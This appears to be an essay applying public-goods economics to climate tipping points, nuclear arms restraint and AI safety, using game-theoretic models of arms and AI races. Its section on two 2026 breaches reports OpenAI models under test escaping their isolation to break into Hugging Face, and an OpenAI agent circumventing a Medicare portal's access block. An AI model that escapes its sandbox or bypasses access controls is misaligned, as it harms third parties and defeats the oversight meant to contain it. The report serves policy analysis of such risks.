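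A treaty can slow the approach to the brink by making countries consider the harm they do to each other. But future generations cannot take part in negotiations, so even a treaty that everyone joins and obeys allows too much warming. In some cases the treaty only delays reaching the brink, which the world would have avoided if each generation had given weight to later ones.

The main results still hold if people care somewhat about their descendants, but countries then have another reason to delay. A country has less reason to cut emissions now if it expects the world to reach the brink in the next generation, when all countries will share the burden of stopping.

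Avoiding the catastrophe depends on everyone recognising in time where the threshold lies. If it could lie anywhere in a wide range, no generation would know that it was the last one able to act, and states would probably face Barrett's prisoners' dilemma again.

Cooperation to avoid a catastrophe also depends on all countries facing it at the same time. If some are more vulnerable than others, each can collapse while the rest carry on. In Maggi and Staiger's model, the others then help only to avoid the cost of taking in refugees. This may not be enough, and under mild conditions some of the most vulnerable countries collapse before the warming stops. A treaty may save some of them, but a small, poor country such as the Maldives has little to offer the others in return for deeper emissions cuts.

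## Goods that depend on states holding back

Preventing a nuclear catastrophe is a mutual-restraint good, which states supply by not doing something. A single government could cause a nuclear catastrophe, whereas a climate catastrophe would result from the emissions of many countries.

Holding back usually costs no money. A country that cuts its emissions may have to pay for new power stations, but one that forgoes nuclear weapons saves the cost of building them. Poor countries therefore don't need rich ones to finance their restraint. The obstacle is that a state may gain a large advantage by cheating while its rivals hold back, and it may be able to cheat in secret.

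### Advantage, fear and secrecy

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table shows one state's payoff each year.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State builds | 5 | 2 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, and both advantage and fear push each state towards building. A state gains 1 by building if its rival holds back, and by building it avoids a loss of 2 if its rival builds. If a state that built alone got only 3, only the fear would remain, and the states would be in an assurance game.

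If the game repeats every year, the prospect of an arms race can restrain both states. In the climate examples, countries preferred to forgive an offender because punishing it would also have hurt them. Here, a state that finds its rival building wants to build too, because doing so raises its payoff from 0 to 2. That makes the threat believable, but it has no effect until the state discovers the violation.

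Suppose a state values each year's payoff at 90% of the previous year's. If its rival discovers a violation after *T* years and then starts building too, the violation pays when

0.9ᵀ < *G*/(*G* + *L*),

where *G* is the yearly gain from building in secret and *L* is the yearly loss from the arms race that follows. In the table, *G* is 1 and *L* is 2, so the secret would have to last 11 years. If building alone were worth 8 instead of 5, four years would be enough. Slow detection may therefore be good enough for a ban on something of little value, but not for a ban on something that would give a state a large advantage.

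The table below compares three kinds of nuclear restraint.

| | Who may gain by breaking ranks | Who can detect it | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using nuclear weapons | A nuclear power that is losing a war | Everyone, at once | The victim or its allies if they have nuclear weapons; otherwise, states willing to isolate the attacker |
| Not acquiring them | A state that feels threatened or wants to dominate its region | Inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, sometimes years late | The UN Security Council, suppliers of nuclear technology, allies, and states willing to attack |
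| Not testing them | A state developing new warheads | Monitoring stations, quickly unless the explosion is very small | Rivals that test in return, and states that impose sanctions |

### Why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Deterrence is a good explanation for restraint between nuclear powers. A state that expects nuclear retaliation would lose by striking, so it gives up no advantage by holding back.

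Deterrence is a weaker explanation for why nuclear powers hold back against states without nuclear weapons. The United States withdrew from Vietnam, and the Soviet Union from Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, presumably without expecting a nuclear response. According to AI Impacts' summary, Barrett attributes this restraint to a taboo. A state that used a nuclear weapon would badly damage its reputation and might end the taboo and bring on a nuclear war. He thinks the taboo was not inevitable and arose partly because governments understood how serious a nuclear war would be.

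In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in detail that American officials came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate as well as dangerous. But self-interest also explains some of their restraint. In 1967 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would bring little military advantage and that American forces would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained them.

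Public opinion may not be a strong barrier either. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. Support for using a nuclear weapon rose sharply when respondents read that it was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the target. The experiment could not show whether leaders would decide the same way, since they would also have to consider other governments' reactions.

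The explanations overlap, because a state that respects a taboo to protect its reputation is also acting in its own interest. The best way to tell them apart would be to study a war in which a nuclear strike was clearly useful and retaliation was unlikely. According to AI Impacts, a nuclear strike would have brought a military advantage in numerous situations. The JASON study suggests that there were fewer such situations than it seems, which leaves little evidence for judging whether states held back because of a taboo or out of prudence.

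### What customary law adds

Unlike a treaty, customary law applies to all states. A customary rule exists if states follow it and believe they are legally obliged to. *Property Rights to the World’s (Linear) Ocean Fisheries in Customary International Law* (Barrett, 2024) uses fishing to show how such a rule might restrain states.

Until the 1970s, states could generally fish anywhere outside other countries' narrow coastal waters. Then, within a few years, a new customary rule allowed each coastal state to reserve the fish within 200 nautical miles of its shore. In Barrett's model, each state first claims a zone. A claim becomes law for everyone only if states generally make the same one; otherwise the old rule stands. Each state then decides how far and how intensively to fish.

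Suppose a state always gains 1 by claiming a wider zone, but loses 3 when all the others claim one. If each state takes the others' claims as given, they all claim a wider zone and each ends up 2 worse off. Under customary law, a state can have a wider zone only if the others have one too, so it prefers not to make the claim. Barrett finds this pattern for fish that migrate across the ocean, such as tuna. Without customary law, states would divide up the whole ocean, although they would all be better off leaving it open. For fish that stay close to shore, self-interest and customary law both lead to exclusive zones.

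Canada's behaviour on the Grand Banks supports this account. Foreign fleets were overfishing just outside Canada's zone, but in 2002 a parliamentary committee rejected a proposal to take control of those waters. The committee noted that few other countries would benefit from a rule allowing this.

Other scholars doubt that customary law has this much influence. Goldsmith and Posner (1999), in *A Theory of Customary International Law*, argue that states comply out of self-interest rather than a sense of obligation. Trachtman and Norman (2005), in *The Customary International Law Game*, find that customary law may affect behaviour under certain conditions. Barrett notes that their approach, which relies on repeated dealings, makes it hard to distinguish obedience to custom from ordinary self-interest.

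Banzhaf (2026) challenges the fishing result, finding that private property becomes more efficient than open access once the model accounts for how intensively states fish and the costs they impose on each other. If he is right, states may have less reason to keep the seas open, and customary law would not be stopping them from doing something harmful.

Weapons are also a harder case for customary law than fishing zones. A state's fishing zone is worth little if other fleets ignore it, so the state needs other governments to accept its claim. A nuclear weapon works whether or not anyone considers it lawful, so customary law can discourage its use only through how other states would respond.

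Powerful states can also resist a rule or shape it. Fon and Parisi, in *Stability And Change In International Customary Law*, explain that a state can gain an exemption from a rule by objecting to it openly and persistently while it is emerging. Nuclear powers have long rejected a complete legal ban on using nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

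### The bargain over nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons, but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 members, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

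Many members also rely on security guarantees from outside the treaty. The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea. Nuclear powers have also promised, with exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against members that don't have them.

In the arms game above, suppose sanctions and the loss of civil technology reduce a state's payoff from building by 1.5. Building alone then gives it 3.5, less than the 4 it gets when both hold back. But if its rival builds, it still gets 0.5 by building and nothing by holding back, so civil technology alone may be too little to offer a state with a dangerous neighbour. An ally's protection could raise the payoff from holding back in that case from 0 to 3, and the state would then do better by holding back whatever its rival did.

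Some guarantees offer less protection than others. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. The assurances were weaker than an alliance, and they did not prevent Russia's invasion.

Detection has also failed at times. Inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then introduced stricter inspections, but each state can choose whether to accept them.

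In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without a final document for the third time in a row. Members must approve the document unanimously, and they last did so in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to diplomats cited in Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The United States in turn criticised Iran for keeping inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*.

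Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the previous two conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue. States are still bound by their obligations after a conference fails, so the failure is weak evidence that restraint is breaking down.

The attacks on Iran may matter more for states' incentives. They show that a state suspected of seeking nuclear weapons may be attacked as well as sanctioned, and that accepting inspections does not guarantee its safety. Some governments may stay well away from nuclear weapons as a result, while others may conclude that they need them and should build them in secret.

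### Why states observe a test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Any one of them can therefore block it, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which needed enough countries to join but no particular ones. China and the United States signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

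North Korea is the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and its last test was in 2017. Most other nuclear powers have limited reason to test. The United States has data from more than 1,000 tests and now maintains its warheads using computer simulations and experiments that don't produce a nuclear explosion. China has carried out only about 45 tests, so it would probably learn more from new ones than the United States would. An American test could therefore leave the United States worse off if China responded by testing too.

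A violation would also be hard to hide. The treaty's monitoring network already operates stations around the world that pick up shock waves, sounds and radioactive particles, and it detected all six North Korean tests. States that have signed but not ratified the treaty also have a general legal duty not to defeat its purpose, unless they make clear that they won't join.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did too. A pause began seven months later, after a rush of tests, and held for nearly three years until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how domestic pressure to resume testing and doubts about verification complicated the talks on a permanent ban. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground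 tests, which were harder to verify.

The present restraint is also under strain. In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denied. Monitoring is least reliable for very small explosions, so such accusations are hard to settle and could give a rival an excuse to test. The draft document at the NPT conference mentioned the risk that Russia, China and the United States would resume testing, according to an analyst quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

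### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, so each country had to rely largely on its own intelligence.

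Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but promised to keep to the treaty's main limits until it expired, and the United States said it would do the same, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*. Restraint can therefore continue for a time without inspections. But satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, and states can load more warheads onto existing missiles faster than they can build new missiles.

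New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving U.S. and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally, but the United States had not replied. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that governments with less information may plan for the worst. In the arms game, this increases the fear that leads states to build weapons even when they want no advantage.

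Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China, which argues that its arsenal is much smaller and that joining talks would be premature. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Russia wants the talks to take British and French weapons into account, and that France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. Adding countries makes it harder to agree on what counts as equal. If a treaty allowed China, Russia and the United States 1,500 warheads each, any two of them acting together would have 3,000 against the third's 1,500.

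In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a statement may strengthen the norm against using nuclear weapons, but it does not limit how many a country builds.

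### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It created no body of inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which also did civilian research. Vaccine research and weapons research can use the same equipment, so a building's contents may not reveal its purpose.

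In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. Scientists who later defected described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

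In the arms game, a violation that brought only a small advantage was worthwhile if it stayed secret for 11 years. The Soviet programme lasted longer than that, and suspicion alone did not stop it. Some of its former scientists said they had assumed that the United States was cheating too. Inspectors might have made this fear harder to sustain and the Soviet programme harder to hide.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real violations and could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The convention still has no inspectorate.

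## Which parts of AI safety are global public goods

In September 2024, scientists from China and the West called AI safety a global public good at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) bases the claim on the risk that all of humanity could suffer if people lost control of a very advanced AI system or misused one. The statement calls for states to cooperate on safety even while they compete over AI capabilities.

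But "AI safety" covers several goods. A March 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI compares four statements from 2024 that used the idea of a global public good (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*). The Venice scientists applied the idea mainly to technical safeguards. Others applied it to scientific understanding of AI, to the ability to govern AI, or to all of these together. It matters which good a treaty is supposed to supply, because each of Barrett's kinds of public good needs a different remedy.

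### Applying the two tests

Freedom from an AI catastrophe is a public good because one country's safety leaves no less for the others, and nobody could withhold it from a country that had contributed nothing. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, makes the same point about the survival of the species and explains why the world underinvests in it. The risk of extinction rises as the world develops more dangerous capabilities and falls as it becomes better able to defend against them. Companies and states keep much of the profit or strategic advantage from these capabilities, while the benefits of defence go largely to rivals and to people not yet born.

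The means of producing safety are more mixed. Blomquist and colleagues sort them into a technical layer of tests and safeguards, a knowledge layer, and an institutional layer of rules and emergency procedures. Published safety research is a public good, but a method that a company keeps secret or patents is a club good. The computing power, money and skilled people that research needs are private goods.

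A developer that adopts a safeguard gets a more reliable product, which it can charge for. It also lowers the risk to outsiders, who pay it nothing. Securing model weights likewise has both private and public benefits. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A developer guards them to protect its investment, but keeping them excludable also provides a public good, because everyone else benefits when criminals and hostile governments don't get the model.

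Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Unlike pure knowledge, they can become less useful with use. If the test questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well without having improved (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Keeping the questions secret keeps the test useful for longer, but then fewer people can use it.

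### Finding a safety method

Discovering a safety method is a single-best-effort public good, because other developers can copy what one laboratory publishes. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. A second discovery may still be useful, as with the polio vaccines.

AI Impacts had reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 essay that applied Barrett's table to "friendly AI", a safe superintelligence that its makers use for the benefit of humanity. The essay discusses the technical problems of giving the system the right values and keeping it under control. AI Impacts classed these problems, taken in isolation, as a single best effort, like asteroid defence, and expected that some government would make a substantial attempt to solve them if there were no race to build the system first.

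This is plausible as long as the research is cheap compared with what one large state stands to lose. The Venice scientists wanted far more spending, and their statement calls for safety research funds that grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, quotes a version that sets the target at a third. Few states would pay that much alone, so they would have to share the cost, as the members of CERN do.

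The essay's other concern is that a government might use superintelligence to benefit only its own country or its political allies. The government could build their interests into the system's values or control the system directly. AI Impacts classifies refraining from this as mutual restraint. It suggests that a taboo like the one on nuclear weapons could develop if every power understood the stakes, and that a treaty between the countries able to build such a system might help.

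The nuclear comparison is weak in one respect. Everyone would know at once if a state used a nuclear weapon, but outsiders might not be able to tell whose interests a government had built into an AI system. By the time they found out, they might be too weak to respond.

AI Impacts also assumes that governments lead AI development, through state projects and control of private firms. It acknowledged that this was not true in 2016, and companies still build the leading systems. A company compares the cost of safety with its own gains and losses, which are much smaller than its country's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that even companies that want to put safety first face pressure from shareholders to cut corners. A government can deal with this by requiring all developers in its country to use a safeguard, but it can't bind developers abroad.

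### Getting every developer to use it

A safety method reduces risk only if developers use it, whereas deflecting an asteroid ends the danger by itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that better tools do little by themselves to spread good practice, and that some incidents may keep happening even though established methods could prevent them.

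Suppose ten developers could each cause a catastrophe, independently of one another, and developer *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of doing so in a given year. The chance that the world avoids a catastrophe that year is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀).

Suppose nine careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 20% chance. The total risk is about 20.7%. One laboratory discovers a method that removes the risk from any developer that uses it. If only the nine careful developers adopt it, the total risk falls to 20%. If only the careless developer adopts it, the total risk falls to 0.9%. Adoption is then very close to a weakest-link good. If the careless developer were certain to cause a catastrophe without the method, the discovery would protect no one unless that developer used it.

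The result changes if the developers are equally dangerous. With a probability of 2% each, the total risk is 18.3%, and it falls to 2% if nine of them adopt the safeguard. Every adopter then makes a large difference, so adoption is closer to an aggregate effort. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the weakest-link case becomes more likely if careful developers adopt each new safeguard quickly and careless ones don't.

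A government's incentive to require the method also depends on how safe foreign developers are. Suppose each of ten states would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the method would lower the chance that one state's developers cause it from 2% to zero. If all other developers are safe, requiring the method is worth 2 to that state. If a foreign developer has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe anyway, it is worth only 0.8. If the requirement costs the state 1, the state would impose it in the first case but not in the second, so the states could be in an assurance game. If it costs 5, no state would impose it out of self-interest alone, even though doing so could save the ten states 20 in total.

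### Two breaches in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how one developer's failure can harm outsiders. Both involved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) run by the American company OpenAI.

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and a research model it had not released was mainly responsible for the break-in. A rule that applied only to released products would therefore not have covered these tests.

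Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the breach. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. How much outsiders can learn from an incident depends on the access the developer gives them.

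Hugging Face is also based in the United States, so its case mainly shows harm spreading from one company to another. The second incident crossed a national border. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

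The harm was small. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The incident shows that harm can cross borders, but it is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which discovered it in August and reported it on 10 September by email to a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it needed the time to check the facts. Other countries depended on China for news of SARS in much the same way.

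The Medicare breach also shows why care by AI developers is often a weaker-link good. Australia could have protected itself with a more secure portal, and a minister has since asked for the data to be moved to a newer portal. Improving its own security would protect a country less against an AI system capable of causing a global catastrophe.

### Weights, evaluations and plans for failure

Securing model weights is a weakest-link good, like securing nuclear materials. If three laboratories hold equally dangerous models, a thief will try the one with the worst security, and extra guards at the other two won't help. Only developers with dangerous models need to take part, though, and most of them already want to prevent theft, so many may need expertise more than pressure. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common security standards without revealing their own defences, as countries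 have done for cryptography. A developer that deliberately publishes its weights is a harder case, because it doesn't want to keep them secret and cannot take them back.

Choosing common evaluations is mostly a coordination problem. If two countries use the same test, each can understand the other's results without repeating the work. One state can supply the tools for everyone. For example, when a network of government AI safety institutes ran a joint trial, it used testing software that Britain and Singapore had each developed.

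Blomquist and colleagues instead treat common safety assessments as an aggregate-effort good, like the phase-out of CFCs, but they also warn that developers may move to countries with looser rules. That risk fits a weakest-link good better, because strict testing in one country cannot make up for another country that lets developers skip the tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also concludes that shared evaluations and standards work only if they cover the developers and activities that create the danger. Getting everyone to act on a bad result is therefore much harder than agreeing on a test.

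The world also needs plans for when safeguards fail. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) expects free riding because preparation benefits many, while the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps resources in reserve. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies state in advance what they would do in various emergencies. Those with good plans could get government contracts or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act on their plans could forfeit a deposit. These incentives resemble Olson's separate reward for each contributor.

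| Component | Does it pass both tests? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | Yes, once published | Single best effort |
| Adoption by developers | The lower risk to outsiders does | Weakest link if one developer accounts for most of the risk; aggregate effort if many do |
| Security of model weights | Protection from stolen models does; the weights must stay excludable | Weakest link |
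| Shared evaluations | Mostly, though tests can wear out | Coordination on which tests to use; weakest link in acting on the results |
| Plans for failure | Mostly | Coordination on procedures; aggregate effort in emergency capacity |
| Not using AI to benefit only one side | Yes | Mutual restraint |
| Freedom from catastrophe | Yes | Weakest link if the danger comes from carelessness; mutual restraint if it comes from building or using a system at all |

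### When safety research also improves capability

A state may have good reason not to publish a safety method. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work on safety also makes AI systems more capable or requires capable systems to begin with. For example, a better understanding of how a model works internally could help people supervise it, but could also help them build a more powerful one. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can improve both its safety and its performance.

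Suppose a rival's use of a method would lower the risk to the state that found it by an amount worth *R*, but would also strengthen the rival at a cost of *K* to that state. The state gains by sharing the method if

*R* > *K*.

Suppose a state gains *R* if a rival's AI systems become safer, and loses *K* by revealing the safety method to that rival. If *R* is 4 and *K* is 3, the state shares the method. If *K* is 6, it keeps the method secret, even though the rival's systems will be less safe. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. *R* was large because both countries feared an accidental war, and *K* was small because the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

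Some safety work is easier to separate from capability. Blomquist and colleagues list tools for detecting harmful content, shutdown mechanisms and procedures for responding to incidents. They consider it much harder to separate alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Companies can exploit the overlap by presenting ordinary improvements in capability as safety work, which is known as safety-washing.

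Bucknall and colleagues examine what rivals could safely work on together. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, help a rival more than one's own country, reveal national secrets or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They assess these risks in four areas and find cooperation less challenging in two of them, methods for verifying claims about AI systems and written protocols.

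Verification can confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, without improving the model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the verification system and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these systems openly and paying people to find flaws. Written protocols carry less risk because they mostly record what all parties already know.

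States may find it harder to cooperate on shared infrastructure and evaluations. A computer cluster built for safety research could also train dangerous models. A method for finding the most a model can do may also help a rival get more out of its own models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks. Tests for false or biased answers reveal much less about how to make a model more capable.

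These judgements are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and Bucknall and colleagues don't compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. The safest area for cooperation may not be the most useful. For example, a protocol that records existing practice reveals little to a rival, but it may not change the rival's behaviour much either.

### Few developers, many people at risk

A handful of states host the companies that build the most advanced AI. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could weaken the accountability of these states and companies by making safety everyone's responsibility. But having so few states involved also makes cooperation easier. Three governments can agree on a weakest-link good more easily than 190 can, and each large state gets a larger share of the benefit from its own safeguards. This advantage would shrink if dangerous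 systems became cheap enough for many countries to build.

Countries without leading developers share the risk but have little control over it, as Australia discovered. Poorer ones may also fear that safety rules will delay their access to AI. Developing countries raised a similar objection to limits on emissions, which the UN climate convention addressed with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some critics answer that safe AI could eventually make every economy much richer. Blomquist and colleagues reply that countries with no say in the rules cannot count on this. If these countries have to give up something valuable for safety, payments like those from the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund would compensate them more reliably.

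Companies may do less safety research if they have to pay for it and then give the results to their competitors. Governments could avoid this by funding the research themselves or by paying companies to publish their results.

### Whether the label hides rivalry

AI capability is partly excludable, since companies can refuse access to their models and governments can restrict exports of advanced chips. It also confers power, and a military lead is valuable because others don't have it. The term "global public good" can therefore mislead by suggesting that states only need to agree on how to share costs.

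This is a strong objection to calling AI itself a global public good, as some of the 2024 statements do. It is a weaker objection to calling freedom from catastrophe a global public good, because a global catastrophe would harm the state that wins the competition as well as the losers. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish safety as an outcome from the tools that produce it, which may remain excludable.

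But a state can value a shared good and still sacrifice some of it for an advantage. Suppose a lead in AI is worth 30 to a state, and a catastrophe would cost it 100 and wipe out the lead. The state would accept an added catastrophe risk of up to about 23% to gain the lead. If a catastrophe would also cost every other state 100, each would bear an expected loss of about 23 at that level of risk and get nothing in return. This resembles the free-driver problem in geoengineering.

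## Restraint between rival AI powers

A state weighing a lead in AI against the risk of catastrophe also has to consider what its rivals will do. It can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or pace, which means developing it only as fast as safety work can keep up. As with weapons, states may race to gain an advantage or because they fear a rival won't hold back, and the remedy depends on the motive.

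### Three games over one prize

Suppose two states each choose once whether to race or pace, and leadership in AI is worth 10. A state that races alone gets all 10. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. A catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 50. Its probability is *q*₁ if one state races, *q*₂ if both do, and zero if neither does.

A lone racer can therefore expect 10 − 50*q*₁, and its rival −50*q*₁. Each state gets 5 − 50*q*₂ if both race and 5 if both pace. Each cell of the table lists a state's payoff from pacing, then its payoff from racing.

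| Risk of catastrophe | Rival paces | Rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*₁ = *q*₂ = 5% | 5 / 7.5 | −2.5 / 2.5 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| *q*₁ = *q*₂ = 20% | 5 / 0 | −10 / −5 | Assurance game |
| *q*₁ = 2%, *q*₂ = 15% | 5 / 9 | −1 / −2.5 | Chicken |

At a risk of 5%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so an agreement to pace needs enforcement. Racing instead of pacing gains a state 2.5 if its rival paces and 5 if its rival races. A penalty above 5 would deter racing in both cases, while one between 2.5 and 5 would work only if the state trusted its rival to pace.

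When the risk is 20%, neither state wants to race alone, so they need reassurance more than penalties. A state will pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will also pace is greater than 10% divided by the risk. That threshold is 50% when the risk is 20%, 83% when it is 12%, and 25% when it is 40%.

In the third case, a second racer adds much more danger than the first. A promise to pace can backfire, because the rival's best response is to race. If neither state has more reason to give way, each races with a probability of about 73%, so both race slightly more than half the time.

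Two conditions determine which game the states are playing. Racing is worthwhile against a rival that paces if *q*₁ is below 10%, and against a rival that races if the second racer adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk. If neither condition holds, each state will pace without any agreement. Governments act on the risk they perceive, so new evidence about the danger can change which game they are playing even if the technology stays the same.

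When one racer is as dangerous as two, a larger potential catastrophe doesn't discourage a state from racing against a rival that is already racing. The state gains 5 by joining in whether it would lose 50 or 5,000 in the catastrophe. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a similar result from Tan's 2025 model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In that model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so its size doesn't affect their decision about when to move first. They can keep racing even when the risk makes their expected payoff from the race negative.

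### A race in which rivals can respond

The states in this example choose only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two profit-maximizing firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't model states.

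Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

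A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

Suppose the hazard is the same, *λ*, at any distance above the threshold, and both firms start exactly on it. If a firm now earns 1 a year and discounts the future at a rate *r*, its expected total profit is

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace, and 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) if both race.

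Both firms therefore prefer that they both pace when

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

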